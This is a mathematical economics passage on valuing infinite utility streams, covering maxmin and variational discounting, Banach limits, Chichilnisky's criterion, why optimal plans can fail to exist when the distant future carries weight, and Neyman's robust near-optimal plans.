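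Asheim and Ekeland accept the inconsistency and treat each generation as a player in a game who applies the criterion afresh and anticipates what later generations will do. In their growth model, where the criterion has no optimal plan, the long-run term makes no difference if the economy starts with a small, highly productive stock of capital. If it starts with a large natural resource of low productivity, generations in equilibrium can conserve more of it than they would under discounting alone, because each understands that depleting it now will also lower utility in the infinite future.

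## Valuing a stream when several weightings are admissible

Two planners who accept Chichilnisky's axioms can still disagree about the discount factor, the weight at infinity and the long-run weighting. A difference in the discount factor alone can lead them to rank plans differently. In a 2001 survey by Martin Weitzman that Dong-Xuan and Bich cite, the discount rates that economists used for long-term projects averaged 3.96 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. Plan A gives 10 every year, and plan B gives 12 for 50 years and 5 ever after. B is better than A at the average rate, where it is worth about 11.00, and at a rate one standard deviation higher, where it is worth 11.75. At a rate one standard deviation lower, B is worth only 7.79, so A is better.

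A planner who cannot defend one weighting against the others can work with a whole set of them.

### Worst cases, penalties and mixtures

The most cautious method is *maxmin*, which gives a stream its lowest value over a set $D$ of admissible weightings:

$$I(x) = \min_{\mu \in D} \int x\,d\mu .$$

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced this rule in 1989 for choice under uncertainty, and Chambers and Echenique applied it to sets of discount factors. If $D$ contains the three discount rates above, B is worth 7.79 and the planner chooses A. The lowest rate determines this choice, however few economists support that rate.

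The *variational* rule softens this by adding a penalty $c(\mu) \ge 0$ to the value under each weighting before taking the minimum:

$$I(x) = \min_{\mu} \Big\{ \int x\,d\mu + c(\mu) \Big\}.$$

The smallest penalty is zero, and a higher penalty means less confidence in the weighting. Suppose the average rate has penalty 0 and the other two have penalty 3. B is then worth $7.79 + 3 = 10.79$ and ranks above A, which is still worth 10. Maxmin is the special case in which every penalty is zero or infinite.

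A third rule, *α-maxmin*, values a stream at $\alpha$ times its worst value plus $1-\alpha$ times its best. With the three rates, it ranks A above B when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.44.

### How preferences determine the set

These rules give up invariance to a common stream, the axiom that forced a single weighting. Dong-Xuan and Bich keep weak order, monotonicity and continuity, and require only that adding the same constant to two streams preserves their ranking. They add *convexity*, meaning that if two streams are each at least as good as a constant $\theta$, so is any mixture of them. A planner who accepts convexity likes to smooth utility over time. For example, if $(1,-1,1,-1,\dots)$ and $(-1,1,-1,1,\dots)$ are equally good, their average, the zero stream, must be at least as good as either.

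Let $I(x)$ again be the constant that is as good as $x$. Invariance to constants gives $I(x+\theta) = I(x)+\theta$. The streams $x - I(x)$ and $y - I(y)$ are both as good as 0, so by convexity their mixtures are at least as good as 0, which makes $I$ concave. A continuous concave function has a linear function touching it from above at every point. So for each $x$ there is a measure $p$ with

$$I(y) - I(x) \le \int (y-x)\,dp \quad \text{for every stream } y.$$

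Taking $y = x+1$ and $y = x-1$ shows that $p$ has total mass one, and taking $y = x+z$ with $z \ge 0$ shows that $p$ is non-negative, so $p$ is a weighting. Let $c(p)$ be the largest amount by which $I(y)$ exceeds $\int y\,dp$ over all $y$. Then $I(x) \le \int x\,dp + c(p)$ for every $p$, with equality when $p$ touches $I$ at $x$, which is the variational rule.

If multiplying two streams by the same positive number also preserves their ranking, then $I(kx) = kI(x)$. Scaling up $y$ then makes any positive excess of $I(y)$ over $\int y\,dp$ arbitrarily large, so every penalty is zero or infinite, and the rule is maxmin.

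The α-maxmin rule is not concave in general, so it needs a different argument. Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2022), in *An α−MaxMin Axiomatisation of Temporally-Biased Multiple Discounts*, call $x$ *robustly* better than $y$, written $x \succsim^* y$, if $x+z \succsim y+z$ for every stream $z$. This ranking is partial, and it holds exactly when $x$ is worth at least as much as $y$ under every weighting in a convex set $\Omega$. The value of $x$ lies between its worst and best values over $\Omega$, so it equals $\alpha_x$ times the worst plus $1-\alpha_x$ times the best, for some $\alpha_x$ that may depend on $x$.

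If we add the axiom that $\alpha_x$ never rises when a robustly better stream replaces $x$, then $\alpha_x$ is the same for every stream. Adding a constant to $x$ doesn't change $\alpha_x$, and a large enough constant makes $x$ robustly better than any given $y$. So $\alpha_x \le \alpha_y$, and exchanging $x$ and $y$ in the argument gives equality.

### Formulas for the worst value

A minimum over infinitely many weightings that nobody can write down sounds hard to use. For several natural sets it has an explicit formula.

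The minimum value of a stream over all weightings is its infimum. The values given by purely finitely additive weightings fill the interval from the stream's liminf to its limsup, so their minimum is the liminf. Dong-Xuan and Bich at one point mistakenly write the liminf as the minimum over all weightings. The stream $(0,1,1,1,\dots)$ has liminf 1, but the weighting that puts all its weight on period 0 gives it the value 0.

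For Banach limits, Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, finds the lowest long-run window average:

$$\min_{\text{Banach limits}} I(x) \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\; \inf_{j \ge 0}\; \frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} x_{j+t}.$$

To see why, let $m_T$ be the infimum of the averages of $x$ over windows of length $T$. Every Banach limit gives $x$ at least $m_T$, for every $T$. A window of length $S+T$ splits into windows of lengths $S$ and $T$, so $(S+T)\,m_{S+T} \ge S\,m_S + T\,m_T$, which implies that $m_T$ converges to its supremum. For each $T$, some window of length $T$ has an average within $1/T$ of $m_T$. Valuing every stream by the limit of its averages over these windows along a free ultrafilter defines a Banach limit, as the block weighting does, and this Banach limit gives $x$ the value $\lim m_T$.

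The order of the limit and the infimum matters. Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, list this rule among several maxmin forms but print the infimum over starting dates outside the limit. Averages from any fixed starting date have the same liminf as those from period 0, so the printed formula gives the liminf of ordinary averages. On the stream with doubling blocks, that liminf is 1/3, but the lowest window average is 0 because the stream contains blocks of zeros longer than any given window.

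This criterion is very cautious. Swapping the ones and zeros in the earlier stream, which has $n$ consecutive ones starting in period $4^n$, gives a stream with a long-run average of 1. But its runs of zeros grow without limit, so its value is 0 and it ranks below a constant stream of 0.01.

Marinacci avoids this verdict by admitting only weightings that agree with the Cesàro average wherever it exists. Their worst value is what he calls the *Pólya index*, the lowest average over the last fraction $\varepsilon$ of a long history, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks:

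$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\; \liminf_{T\to\infty}\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon T} \sum_{t=(1-\varepsilon)T}^{T} x_t .$$

The rare bad runs now have no effect, because they fill a vanishing share of any such stretch. The index also equals the highest Cesàro average among streams that have one and never exceed $x$. Half of this is immediate, because every admissible weighting gives $x$ at least as high a value as any stream below it. By the Hahn-Banach theorem, some weighting attains the bound. By the earlier results on bounded permutations, this set of weightings is the linear, boundedly anonymous class.

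The most common criterion for undiscounted payoffs is the liminf of the averages $\mu_T(x)$ over the first $T$ periods. Marinacci showed that it is the minimum over a strictly smaller set of weightings, but could not identify the axiom that narrows the larger set to the smaller one. Nakamura's mean consistency is that axiom. If every weighting in $D$ gives no weight to any finite stretch of time, then by the argument used for a single weighting, the worst value in $D$ is at least $\liminf \mu_T(x)$, so every member of $D$ lies within Nakamura's bounds. If $D$ contains all the weightings within those bounds, the worst value is exactly the liminf of the averages.

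| Admissible weightings | Worst value | $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ | Rare, growing runs of zeros | Doubling blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero mass on every period | liminf of the stream | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banach limits | lowest long-run window average | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeing with the Cesàro average | Pólya index | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Within Nakamura's bounds | liminf of the averages | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Limits of discounting as $\delta \to 1$ | liminf of the discounted values | 1/2 | 1 | about 0.497 |

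Khan and Stinchcombe connect the last two rows to uncertainty about how long a society will last. If it lasts a random number $N$ of periods, utility in period $t$ counts only if $N > t$, so expected total utility is $\sum_t P(N>t)\,x_t$. Dividing by the expected duration $E(N)$ gives weights $P(N>t)/E(N)$ that add up to one. A known end date gives a plain average over the first $N$ periods, and a constant risk of ending gives discounting. No weight exceeds $1/E(N)$, so each period's weight tends to zero as the expected duration grows. The weights also never increase with $t$, so the absolute differences between successive weights add up to at most $1/E(N)$, and every limit is a Banach limit. On this reading, the gap between 1/3 and 0.497 for the block stream comes from uncertainty about the end date, which smooths the average.

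A rule that takes the worst case over patient weightings can ignore large gains. If the stream $(0,0,0,\dots)$ is raised to 1 in every even period, half of all generations benefit, but the liminf stays at 0. *Planning for the long run* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2018) therefore studies patient criteria that also respect the Pareto criterion, except for gains confined to null sets.

### What patience implies for a set

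Finite anonymity forces a single weighting to give every period mass zero, but a maxmin rule over a set of weightings can satisfy it even when some of them give periods positive mass. For example, the worst-period rule is maxmin over all weightings, including every form of discounting. It values a stream at its infimum, which does not change when finitely many periods are permuted.

This affects a result that Dong-Xuan and Bich attribute to Yann Rébillé's 2007 paper *Patience in some non-additive models*. As they report it, a maxmin planner who satisfies "patience" uses only purely finitely additive weightings. They define patience as finite anonymity, under which the worst-period rule is a counterexample. The conclusion holds under Khan and Stinchcombe's stronger definition, which requires indifference between any two streams that differ in only finitely many periods. If some weighting in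 $D$ gave period $t$ a mass $m > 0$, then taking one unit from period $t$ of the zero stream would lower its worst value to $-m$ or less, so the planner would not be indifferent.

Theorem 6 of Dong-Xuan and Bich gives the same conclusion by permuting changes instead of streams. A change $d$ is an *improving sequence* from $x$ if $x + d \succsim x$. Their axiom requires that $d$ still be improving after any permutation of finitely many of its entries. The worst-period rule violates this axiom. From $x = (-1,0,0,\dots)$, the change $(1,-1,0,\dots)$ leaves the worst period at $-1$, so it is improving. With its first two entries swapped, the change produces $(-2,1,0,\dots)$, whose worst period is $-2$.

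The proof uses the touching weightings. Let $p$ touch $I$ at $x$, let $d$ be any change, and let $k = I(x+d) - I(x)$. The change $d - k$ leaves the value of $x$ as it was, so it is improving, and so is the permuted change $d_\sigma - k$. Hence

$$0 \;\le\; I(x + d_\sigma - k) - I(x) \;\le\; \int d_\sigma\,dp \;-\; k .$$

So $I(x+d) - I(x) \le \int d_\sigma\,dp$ for every $d$, which means that $p$ with its periods permuted also touches $I$ at $x$. Averaging over all permutations of the first $n$ periods gives a weighting that touches $I$ at $x$ and puts equal mass, at most $1/n$, on each of those periods. As $n$ grows, these weightings have a limit point that also touches $I$ at $x$ and puts zero mass on every period. The planner can therefore compute the value of any stream using only purely finitely additive weightings.

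### Delaying an improvement

Dong-Xuan and Bich's main axiom is that if $x + d \succsim x$, then $x + (0,d) \succsim x$, where $(0,d)$ is the change $d$ begun one period later. A project worth adopting now should still be worth adopting if it starts next year.

Chichilnisky's criterion violates this axiom. With $\lambda = 0.22$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the planner of the previous section gained by switching from A to B immediately but lost by making the same switch one period later.

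Theorem 5 says that a preference satisfies the variational axioms and the delay axiom exactly when

$$I(x) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{D}} \Big\{ \int x\,dp + c(p) \Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ contains the geometric weightings $(1-\delta)(1,\delta,\delta^2,\dots)$ with $0 \le \delta < 1$, the Banach limits, and nothing else. (For $\delta = 0$ all the weight is on period 0.)

The first half of the proof repeats the argument for permutations. If $p$ touches $I$ at $x$ and doesn't put all its weight on period 0, then so does the weighting

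$$s(p)(A) = \frac{p(A+1)}{1 - p(\{0\})},$$

where $A+1$ is the set $A$ moved one period later. This is what remains of $p$ once period 0 has passed, rescaled to total mass one. The touching weightings form a compact convex set, and $s$ maps that set continuously into itself, so by the Schauder-Tychonoff theorem some touching weighting satisfies $s(p) = p$.

We can now identify these fixed points using the Yosida-Hewitt decomposition. Delay replaces $p(A)$ with $p(A+1)$, which preserves both countable additivity and pure finite additivity. Since the decomposition is unique, if delay multiplies $p$ by a number $\kappa$, it also multiplies $p_c$ and $p_p$ by $\kappa$.

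For the countably additive part, this means $p(\{t+1\}) = \kappa\,p(\{t\})$. The masses form a geometric sequence with ratio $\kappa$, which has a finite sum only if $\kappa < 1$ or every mass is zero. The purely finitely additive part gives period 0 no weight, so a delay leaves its total mass unchanged, and $\kappa$ must be 1 unless this part is zero. One part must therefore be zero, so $p$ is either geometric, with a delay multiplying a stream's value by $\delta$, or a Banach limit, with a delay leaving the value unchanged.

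In a mixture of the two, each delay shrinks only the weight on individual dates, so the weight at infinity becomes a larger share of the remaining total, as it did for the planner who kept Chichilnisky's original weights.

Further axioms shrink $\mathcal{D}$. Monotone continuity removes the Banach limits and leaves what Dong-Xuan and Bich call *variational discounting*, a minimum over discount factors in which the penalty $c(\delta)$ grows without bound as $\delta$ approaches 1. If the planner must also rank one stream above another whenever every expert in a group does, the penalty is infinite for every discount factor that no expert recommends. Indifference to dropping the first period instead removes the geometric weightings. With zero penalty on every Banach limit, the result is Marinacci's lowest window average.

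That indifference would not be enough without the delay axiom. The liminf of a stream also ignores the first period, yet some of the weightings behind it are not shift-invariant. Marinacci's test shows this. The average of $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ and $(0,1,0,1,\dots)$ is a constant 1/2, but shifting only the first stream makes the two identical, and the liminf of their average falls to 0. Marinacci's axiom requires that such a shift make no difference for any set of periods $A$ and its complement. The worst value of $\mu(A \text{ shifted}) + 1 - \mu(A)$ over the set of weightings must then be 1, so no weighting in the set can give $A$ less mass after the shift. The same argument applied to the complement shows that each weighting is shift-invariant.

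### Separating the close and the distant future

Theorem 5 does not allow a planner to give fixed shares to discounting and to the long run. Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2018), in *A not so myopic axiomatization of discounting*, instead begin with two rankings of streams. In the *close-future order*, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ up to $\varepsilon$ whenever both streams receive the same continuation from a late enough date. The *distant-future order* compares the streams when they have the same beginning and differ only after a late date.

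They assume that each order can always compare a stream with a constant. The overall value is then

$$I(x) = (1-\lambda)\,I_c(x) + \lambda\,I_d(x),$$

where $I_c$ and $I_d$ represent the two orders. The weight $\lambda$ may vary within a fixed interval, and the planner either always uses the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest value or always the one that gives the highest. For plan B with $\delta = 0.95$, the close value is 11.46 and the distant value is 5. If $\lambda$ can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the cautious planner values B at 9.52 and chooses A, while the optimistic one values it at 10.81 and chooses B.

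In the later paper, each weighting in the set $\Omega$ behind the robust ranking has the form $(1-\lambda)\omega + \lambda\varphi$, with $\omega$ countably additive, $\varphi$ purely finitely additive, and $\lambda$ free to differ from one weighting to the next. This is the Yosida-Hewitt decomposition applied to every member of the set. To restrict $\omega$ and $\varphi$, Drugeon and Ha-Huy use a delay axiom of their own. For any constant $b$,

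$$x \succsim^* b \quad \text{implies} \quad x \succsim^* (b,x) \succsim^* b .$$

If every weighting ranks $x$ at least as high as $b$, then receiving $b$ for one period and then $x$ must be no better than $x$ and no worse than $b$ under every weighting.

Under a condition that keeps the close-future weights from shifting out to infinity, the admissible $\omega$ are the geometric weightings and their mixtures. If the axiom applies only to streams that start with one period of $b$, a further axiom yields quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which the step from the present to the next period has its own factor $\delta_0$. The weights are then $1-\delta_0$, $\delta_0(1-\delta)$, $\delta_0\delta(1-\delta)$ and so on.

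The admissible $\varphi$ are Banach limits. If $b$ is below every entry of $x$, then $x$ is robustly at least as good as $b$, and hence as $(b,x)$. Applying this to later and later tails gives $\varphi(x) \ge \varphi(0,x)$, because the dated part of the comparison vanishes. The same argument for $-x$ gives the reverse inequality. Drugeon and Ha-Huy therefore describe Banach limits as the distant-future counterpart of geometric discounting. Under either kind of weighting, delaying two streams by the same number of periods cannot reverse their ranking.

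Mixtures remain admissible here because the axiom restricts only the comparisons that hold under every weighting, not each weighting separately. A set whose only member is a mixture violates the axiom. Suppose the mixture gives $x$ the value 0, with a positive dated part and a negative long-run part. Delaying $x$ shrinks only the dated part, so $(0,x)$ has negative value even though $x$ is as good as 0.

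Now let the set contain the geometric weighting $\omega$, the Banach limit $\varphi$, and all their mixtures. If $x \succsim^* b$, then the value of $(b,x)$ is $(1-\delta)b + \delta\,\omega(x)$ under $\omega$, which lies between $b$ and $\omega(x)$, and $\varphi(x)$ under $\varphi$. Both satisfy the axiom, so every mixture does too.

Conversely, a closed convex set that satisfies the axiom and contains a mixture $q$ of $\omega$ and $\varphi$ must contain both $\omega$ and $\varphi$. Since $(b,x)$ must be no worse than $b$, the set contains $s(q)$, and repeating the step leads to $\varphi$. Since $(b,x)$ must be no better than $x$, the set also contains the part of $q$ lost in a delay, rescaled to mass one. This rescaled part is $\omega$, because the Banach limit loses nothing in a delay.

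A mixture values every stream between $\omega(x)$ and $\varphi(x)$, so including mixtures never changes the worst or best value. A planner who wants $\lambda = 0.25$ and no other value cannot impose the delay axiom on the overall robust ranking. Imposing it separately on the close-future and distant-future orders still yields geometric weights and Banach limits, and leaves $\lambda$ free.

One of Drugeon and Ha-Huy's final formulas, which makes $I_d(x)$ a mixture of the limsup and liminf of $x$, needs a correction. It uses both the delay axiom and an axiom of "prudence" about the distant future, and the two conflict. Every Banach limit assigns 1/2 to $(0,1,0,1,\dots)$, but prudence requires a worst distant value of 0 and a best of 1. Under the delay axiom, the extremes over all Banach limits are the lowest and highest long-run window averages.

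### Weights that do not add up

Instead of a set of additive weightings, a planner can use one non-additive weight. A *capacity* $v$ gives the empty set 0, gives $\mathbb{N}$ 1, and never gives a set less than it gives one of its subsets. The Choquet integral of a non-negative stream is

$$\int_0^\infty v(\{t : x_t \ge a\})\,da ,$$

which adds up, over all utility levels $a$, the weight of the periods that reach that level. The *core* of $v$ is the set of weightings that give every set at least as much as $v$ does. If $v$ is *convex*, meaning that $v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B) \ge v(A) + v(B)$, the Choquet integral equals the lowest value over the core, so it is a maxmin rule.

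Marinacci obtains the liminf in this way from the capacity that assigns 1 to sets that omit only finitely many periods and 0 to all other sets. The core of this capacity consists of the purely finitely additive weightings. Giving this capacity weight $\lambda$ and discounting weight $1-\lambda$ produces a weighted sum of the liminf and discounted utility, the non-linear rule that passes Chichilnisky's tests against dictatorship.

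Chateauneuf and Ventura use Rébillé's generalisation of the Yosida-Hewitt decomposition to determine which convex capacities have at least one continuous measure in their core. They also characterise the exact capacities whose core contains only continuous measures. A capacity $v$ is *exact* if, for each set $A$, $v(A)$ is the lowest weight that any measure in the core gives to $A$.

On $\mathbb{N}$, the continuity in question amounts to countable additivity, which makes the second property simple to test. Every weighting in the core of an exact capacity $v$ is countably additive precisely when $v(\{0,\dots,n-1\})$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows. The squared discount weight, $v(A) = \big(\sum_{t \in A} 0.1 \times 0.9^t\big)^2$, satisfies this condition because $(1-0.9^n)^2$ tends to 1. The capacity behind the worst-period rule does not, because it gives 0 to every set except $\mathbb{N}$, and its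 core contains every weighting, countably additive or not.

When a core or any other closed set contains weightings with different values of $\lambda$, a maxmin planner treats distant gains and losses differently. The value of a permanent gain of one unit, added to the zero stream, tends to the lowest $\lambda$ in the set as the gain starts later and later. The value of a permanent loss of one unit tends to minus the highest $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 0.3, the planner's valuations of delayed gains alone would suggest that the planner puts no weight at infinity, but a permanent loss of one unit has a value of $-0.3$ or less however late it begins.

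## Choosing the best plan when the distant future has its own weight

A criterion that ranks every pair of utility streams may still leave a planner with no best feasible plan. Chichilnisky's criterion, which adds a long-run value to a discounted sum, can fail in this way even when the only choice is when to act.

### A reform that is always worth postponing

Suppose a reform costs 10 units of utility in the period when a planner carries it out, and yields 1 unit in every later period. Without it, every period has utility 0. Let the weighting put $1-\lambda$ on discounting with $\delta = 0.9$ and $\lambda$ at infinity. If the reform happens in period $T$, the discounted value of the stream is

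$$0.1 \times (-10) \times 0.9^T + 0.9^{T+1} = -0.1 \times 0.9^T .$$

The stream converges to 1, so its long-run value is 1 for every choice of long-run weighting. The total is

$$W(T) = \lambda - 0.1\,(1-\lambda)\,0.9^T .$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, immediate reform is worth 0.175. Reform after one period is worth 0.1825, after ten periods about 0.224, and after fifty about 0.2496. Each postponement raises the value, and no date reaches the supremum of 0.25. Never reforming is worth 0, less than reforming at any date.

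Choosing the date by lottery doesn't help. If $p_T$ is the probability of reform in period $T$ and these probabilities add up to $q$, the lottery is worth $\lambda q - 0.1(1-\lambda)\sum_T p_T\, 0.9^T$. This is always less than $\lambda$, because either $q$ is below one or the subtracted sum is positive.

The problem disappears at both extremes. With $\lambda = 0$ the best plan is never to reform, and with $\lambda = 1$ every reform date is worth 1, so all of them are optimal. It also disappears when $\delta$ exceeds $10/11$, because the reform is then worthwhile on discounting alone. Immediate reform is best in that case, since delay wastes a benefit. The problem arises when reform lowers the dated part of the value but raises the long-run part, and it then occurs for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. Even with $\lambda = 0.01$, reform in period 22 or later beats no reform.

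### Planners who never act

Suppose $\lambda = 0.25$ and the planner applies the criterion afresh in every period. Until the reform is made, the planner faces the same choices as in period 0. Reforming now is worth 0.175 and reforming next period is worth 0.1825, so the planner waits every period. The outcome is the stream of zeros, which this planner ranks below every plan that includes the reform.

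In every period the planner prefers later reform to earlier reform, and any reform to none. Because this ranking never reverses, the postponement is not due to the time inconsistency that reversed the ranking of plans A and B. A planner who keeps the original weights of period 0 has the same preferences and would also keep postponing, though for smaller and smaller gains.

Reversals appear when $\lambda$ is below $1/11$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, today's planner values reform in period 22 at about 0.041 and prefers it to no reform. But a planner who starts afresh in period 22 values immediate reform at $-0.045$ and prefers never to reform.

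One response is a law that fixes the date in advance. A later date would always be better, so the legislator has to stop somewhere, and can reasonably do so once the remaining gain is negligible. Reform in period 41 is within 0.001 of the supremum. If the planner in period 41 still uses the original weights, further delay would gain less than 0.001, so the planner has little reason to reopen the decision. But a planner who starts afresh in period 41 once again sees a possible gain of almost 0.075 and moves the date to period 82. Near-optimal plans therefore need either a binding commitment or a planner who keeps the original weights.

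A lottery partly solves the problem. Reforming with probability 1 percent in each period is worth about 0.243, and it is worth the same to a planner who starts afresh in any later period before the reform. Such a planner has little to gain from revising the policy until the draw selects the present period. Reforming then is worth 0.175, while waiting for the next draw is worth about 0.244.

The game between generations that Asheim and Ekeland study has equilibria in their growth model, but the corresponding game for the reform has none when $\lambda > 1/11$, even if generations may randomise. Let $p_t$ be the probability that generation $t$ reforms if nobody has done so before. If the sum of the $p_t$ is infinite, reform is certain to happen eventually, so each generation does better by leaving it to a later one. Every $p_t$ is then zero, which contradicts the infinite sum. If the sum is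 finite, generations far enough in the future can expect almost no help from their successors, so they do better by acting themselves. Their $p_t$ then equal one, which contradicts the finite sum.

### Why the maximum disappears

As $T$ grows, the reform streams converge period by period to the stream of zeros, because every period comes before the reform once $T$ is large enough. Their values converge to $\lambda$, but the stream of zeros is worth 0. The value is therefore not continuous under period-by-period convergence, for the same reason that monotone convergence fails.

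A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. Under period-by-period convergence, the reform streams and the stream of zeros together form a compact set, but the criterion isn't continuous on it. The criterion is continuous in the sup norm, but the set is no longer compact, because any two reform streams are 11 units apart and so no sequence of distinct reform streams converges.

Asheim and Ekeland find the same combination in Ramsey's growth model, where society divides output between consumption and adding to a stock. The path that maximises discounted utility approaches a stock whose marginal product equals the discount rate, although a larger stock would support higher consumption for ever. Society can improve on any feasible path by following the discounted optimum for a very long time and then changing course. If consumption on the original path approaches the discounted optimum's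 long-run level, society then builds up a larger stock. If it does not, society then switches to a path with the same long-run behaviour as the original.

Only postponed gains cause this difficulty. If the signs are reversed, so that a project yields 10 units once and costs 1 unit in every later period, its value is $0.1(1-\lambda)0.9^T - \lambda$, which falls as $T$ grows. The best plan is to do it now if $\lambda < 1/11$ and never if $\lambda > 1/11$. The value still jumps in the limit, from $-\lambda$ to 0, but a best plan exists because the jump is upward.

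Replacing the weight at infinity with very patient discounting ensures that a best plan exists again. If the weighting puts 0.75 on discounting with $\delta = 0.9$ and 0.25 on discounting with $\delta = 0.999999$, the best date for the reform is period 98. Each additional 9 in the second discount factor delays the best date by about 22 periods. The value of reforming in period 41 is within 0.001 of the best plan's value under this weighting too.

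### Conditions that restore a best plan

According to an existence theorem in Chichilnisky's *Avoiding extinction* (2009), the criterion has an optimal plan if the variation of the feasible paths is uniformly bounded, for example because consumption of a resource can change only so fast. In the proof, she argues that the criterion is continuous in the sup norm and that bounded variation makes the feasible set compact.

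The second step fails for infinite streams. The reform streams are a counterexample, since the absolute period-to-period changes in each add up to at most 21 (a fall of 10 and a rise of 11). Limiting the speed of change doesn't help either, because adding zeros at the start of a stream that begins at 0 doesn't alter its period-to-period changes.

The theorem holds if one assumes sup-norm compactness directly. For a closed, bounded set of convergent streams, this means that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a single date after which all the streams stay within $\varepsilon$ of their limits. To argue for existence on physical grounds, one would therefore have to show that the feasible paths have such a common date for every $\varepsilon$, which slow adjustment, if anything, makes harder.

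Another approach is to let the discount rate fall over time. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, summarises theorems on renewable resources in which the rate falls to zero. Figuières and Tidball (2012), in *Sustainable Exploitation of a Natural Resource*, note that with renewable resources, a discount rate that falls to zero is generally necessary and sufficient for an optimum to exist, whereas with an exhaustible resource an optimum generally exists even without this condition.

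The reform example makes the reason visible. With dated weights $1/((t+1)(t+2))$, the periods after $T$ together weigh $T+1$ times as much as period $T$. From period 10 onwards the dated part therefore favours the reform as well, and

$$W(T) = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{T-9}{(T+1)(T+2)} .$$

This is highest at both $T = 19$ and $T = 20$. A planner who keeps these weights reforms on one of those dates, but one who starts afresh in period 19 faces the original problem again and waits at least another 19 periods. An optimal plan exists here, and only time inconsistency prevents the planner from carrying it out.

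Figuières and Tidball keep the discount factor constant and restrict the plans instead. They take two rules for harvesting a resource, one that maximises discounted utility and one that leads to the best sustainable level, and consider only mixtures that give weight $\gamma$ to the first and $1-\gamma$ to the second. The value is continuous in $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, so some mixture is best. But it may be easy to find a better plan outside this restricted family. For example, if the reform planner can choose only a single lottery between immediate reform and no reform, the best choice with $\lambda = 0.25$ is immediate reform, even though waiting one period would be better.

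### The time value of money principle

Neyman (2023) argues in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs* that economists have put too much emphasis on exact optimisation, since nobody knows their own weights exactly. Neyman looks for plans that are nearly best under every weighting close to the planner's, much as a bank limits how much value its portfolio can lose when interest rates change.

The result depends on the *time value of money principle*. If the running total of $x$ is at least that of $y$ at every date, then $x$ must be at least as good as $y$. This is natural when saving is costless, because whoever receives a payoff early can hold it until later. Neyman calls a real-valued function on bounded streams a *valuation* if it is additive, gives $(1,1,1,\dots)$ the value 1 and satisfies this principle. The valuations are exactly the functions

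$$v(x) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} w_t x_t + \lambda\,\varphi(x), \qquad w_0 \ge w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots,$$

where $0 \le \lambda \le 1$, the $w_t$ add up to one and $\varphi$ is one of Nakamura's weightings, which keep the value between the liminf and limsup of the averages $\mu_T(x)$.

The Yosida-Hewitt decomposition gives the two parts, and the principle restricts each of them. Moving one unit from period $t$ to period $t+1$ lowers the running total at date $t$ and leaves it unchanged at every other date, so the weights cannot increase over time. For the long-run part, suppose the averages $\mu_T(x)$ stay below $c$ from date $n$ onwards. Compare $x$ with a stream that has very large utility in the first $n$ periods and $c$ in every later one. The second stream's running total is always higher, and its long-run value is $c$, so $\varphi(x) \le c$. Applying this to $-x$ gives the lower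 bound.

The block weighting violates both this principle and mean consistency because it assigns a value of 1 to the stream with doubling blocks, which exceeds the limsup of that stream's averages.

Neyman treats two valuations as close if they give nearly the same weight to each single period. All valuations with $\lambda = 1$ are then at distance zero from one another, and discounting with $\delta$ near one is close to all of them. A feasible plan $f$ is a *robust ε-optimiser* at $v$ if, for all valuations $u$ and $w$ close enough to $v$ and every feasible plan $g$,

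$$u(f) \ge w(g) - \varepsilon .$$

This is a stronger requirement than being nearly optimal under each valuation separately. If the block stream is the only feasible plan, it is optimal under every valuation. But its value under valuations with $\lambda = 1$ can be anything from $1/3$ to $2/3$, so it isn't robust for any $\varepsilon$ below $1/3$.

Robustness can also favour a plan that is never exactly optimal. In one of Neyman's examples, a planner chooses between a constant stream of 1 and streams such as $(2,2,0,2,0,2,0,0,0,\dots)$, which alternate between 2 and 0 after the first payment and eventually stay at 0. Suppose the planner knows only that the weighting is countably additive and that no period weighs more than 0.01. For any such weighting, some sufficiently long alternating stream beats the constant stream, but by no more than 0.02. Since each alternating stream is nearly worthless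 under a long enough average, the constant stream is the sensible choice.

### Near-optimal plans in Markov decision processes

A finite *Markov decision process* has finitely many states, with finitely many actions available in each. The current state and the chosen action determine the payoff and the probability of each possible next state. The reform problem has two states, before and after the reform, and only the first has more than one action.

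Neyman proves that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, every finite Markov decision process has a robust ε-optimiser at every valuation. In the main version of the theorem, a strategy's stream is its sequence of expected payoffs per period. For a given $\varepsilon$, a finite list of strategies covers all valuations, and if the planner may randomise, the strategy can vary continuously with the valuation.

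The proof also gives a way to find such a strategy. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that some *stationary* strategy, one whose action depends only on the current state, is optimal for all discount factors close enough to one. Let $g(s)$ be its long-run average payoff from state $s$, and let $N$ be a date after which the remaining dated weights are negligible. The actions before $N$ are found by working backwards from $N$, where arriving in state $s$ is worth $g(s)$ times all the remaining weight. From $N$ onwards, the plan follows Blackwell's strategy.

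In the reform problem, both states have a long-run average of 1, so waiting until $N$ does not lower the long-run average. Before $N$, the reform is worse than waiting under the dated weights. The planner following this method therefore waits until $N$ and then reforms at once. For $N = 41$, this is the committed plan described earlier. Neyman adds that the theorem fails without the time value of money principle, even if the dated weights are positive and never increase.

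To work backwards, the planner needs a summary of everything that follows the current period. Under discounting, the single number $V_\delta(x)$ is enough, since the stream $(c, x)$, which gives $c$ now and $x$ afterwards, has value $(1-\delta)c + \delta V_\delta(x)$. If the criterion also has a shift-invariant long-run part, the planner needs both the discounted and the long-run value of $x$, because delaying $x$ by one period multiplies its discounted value by $\delta$ but leaves its long-run value unchanged.

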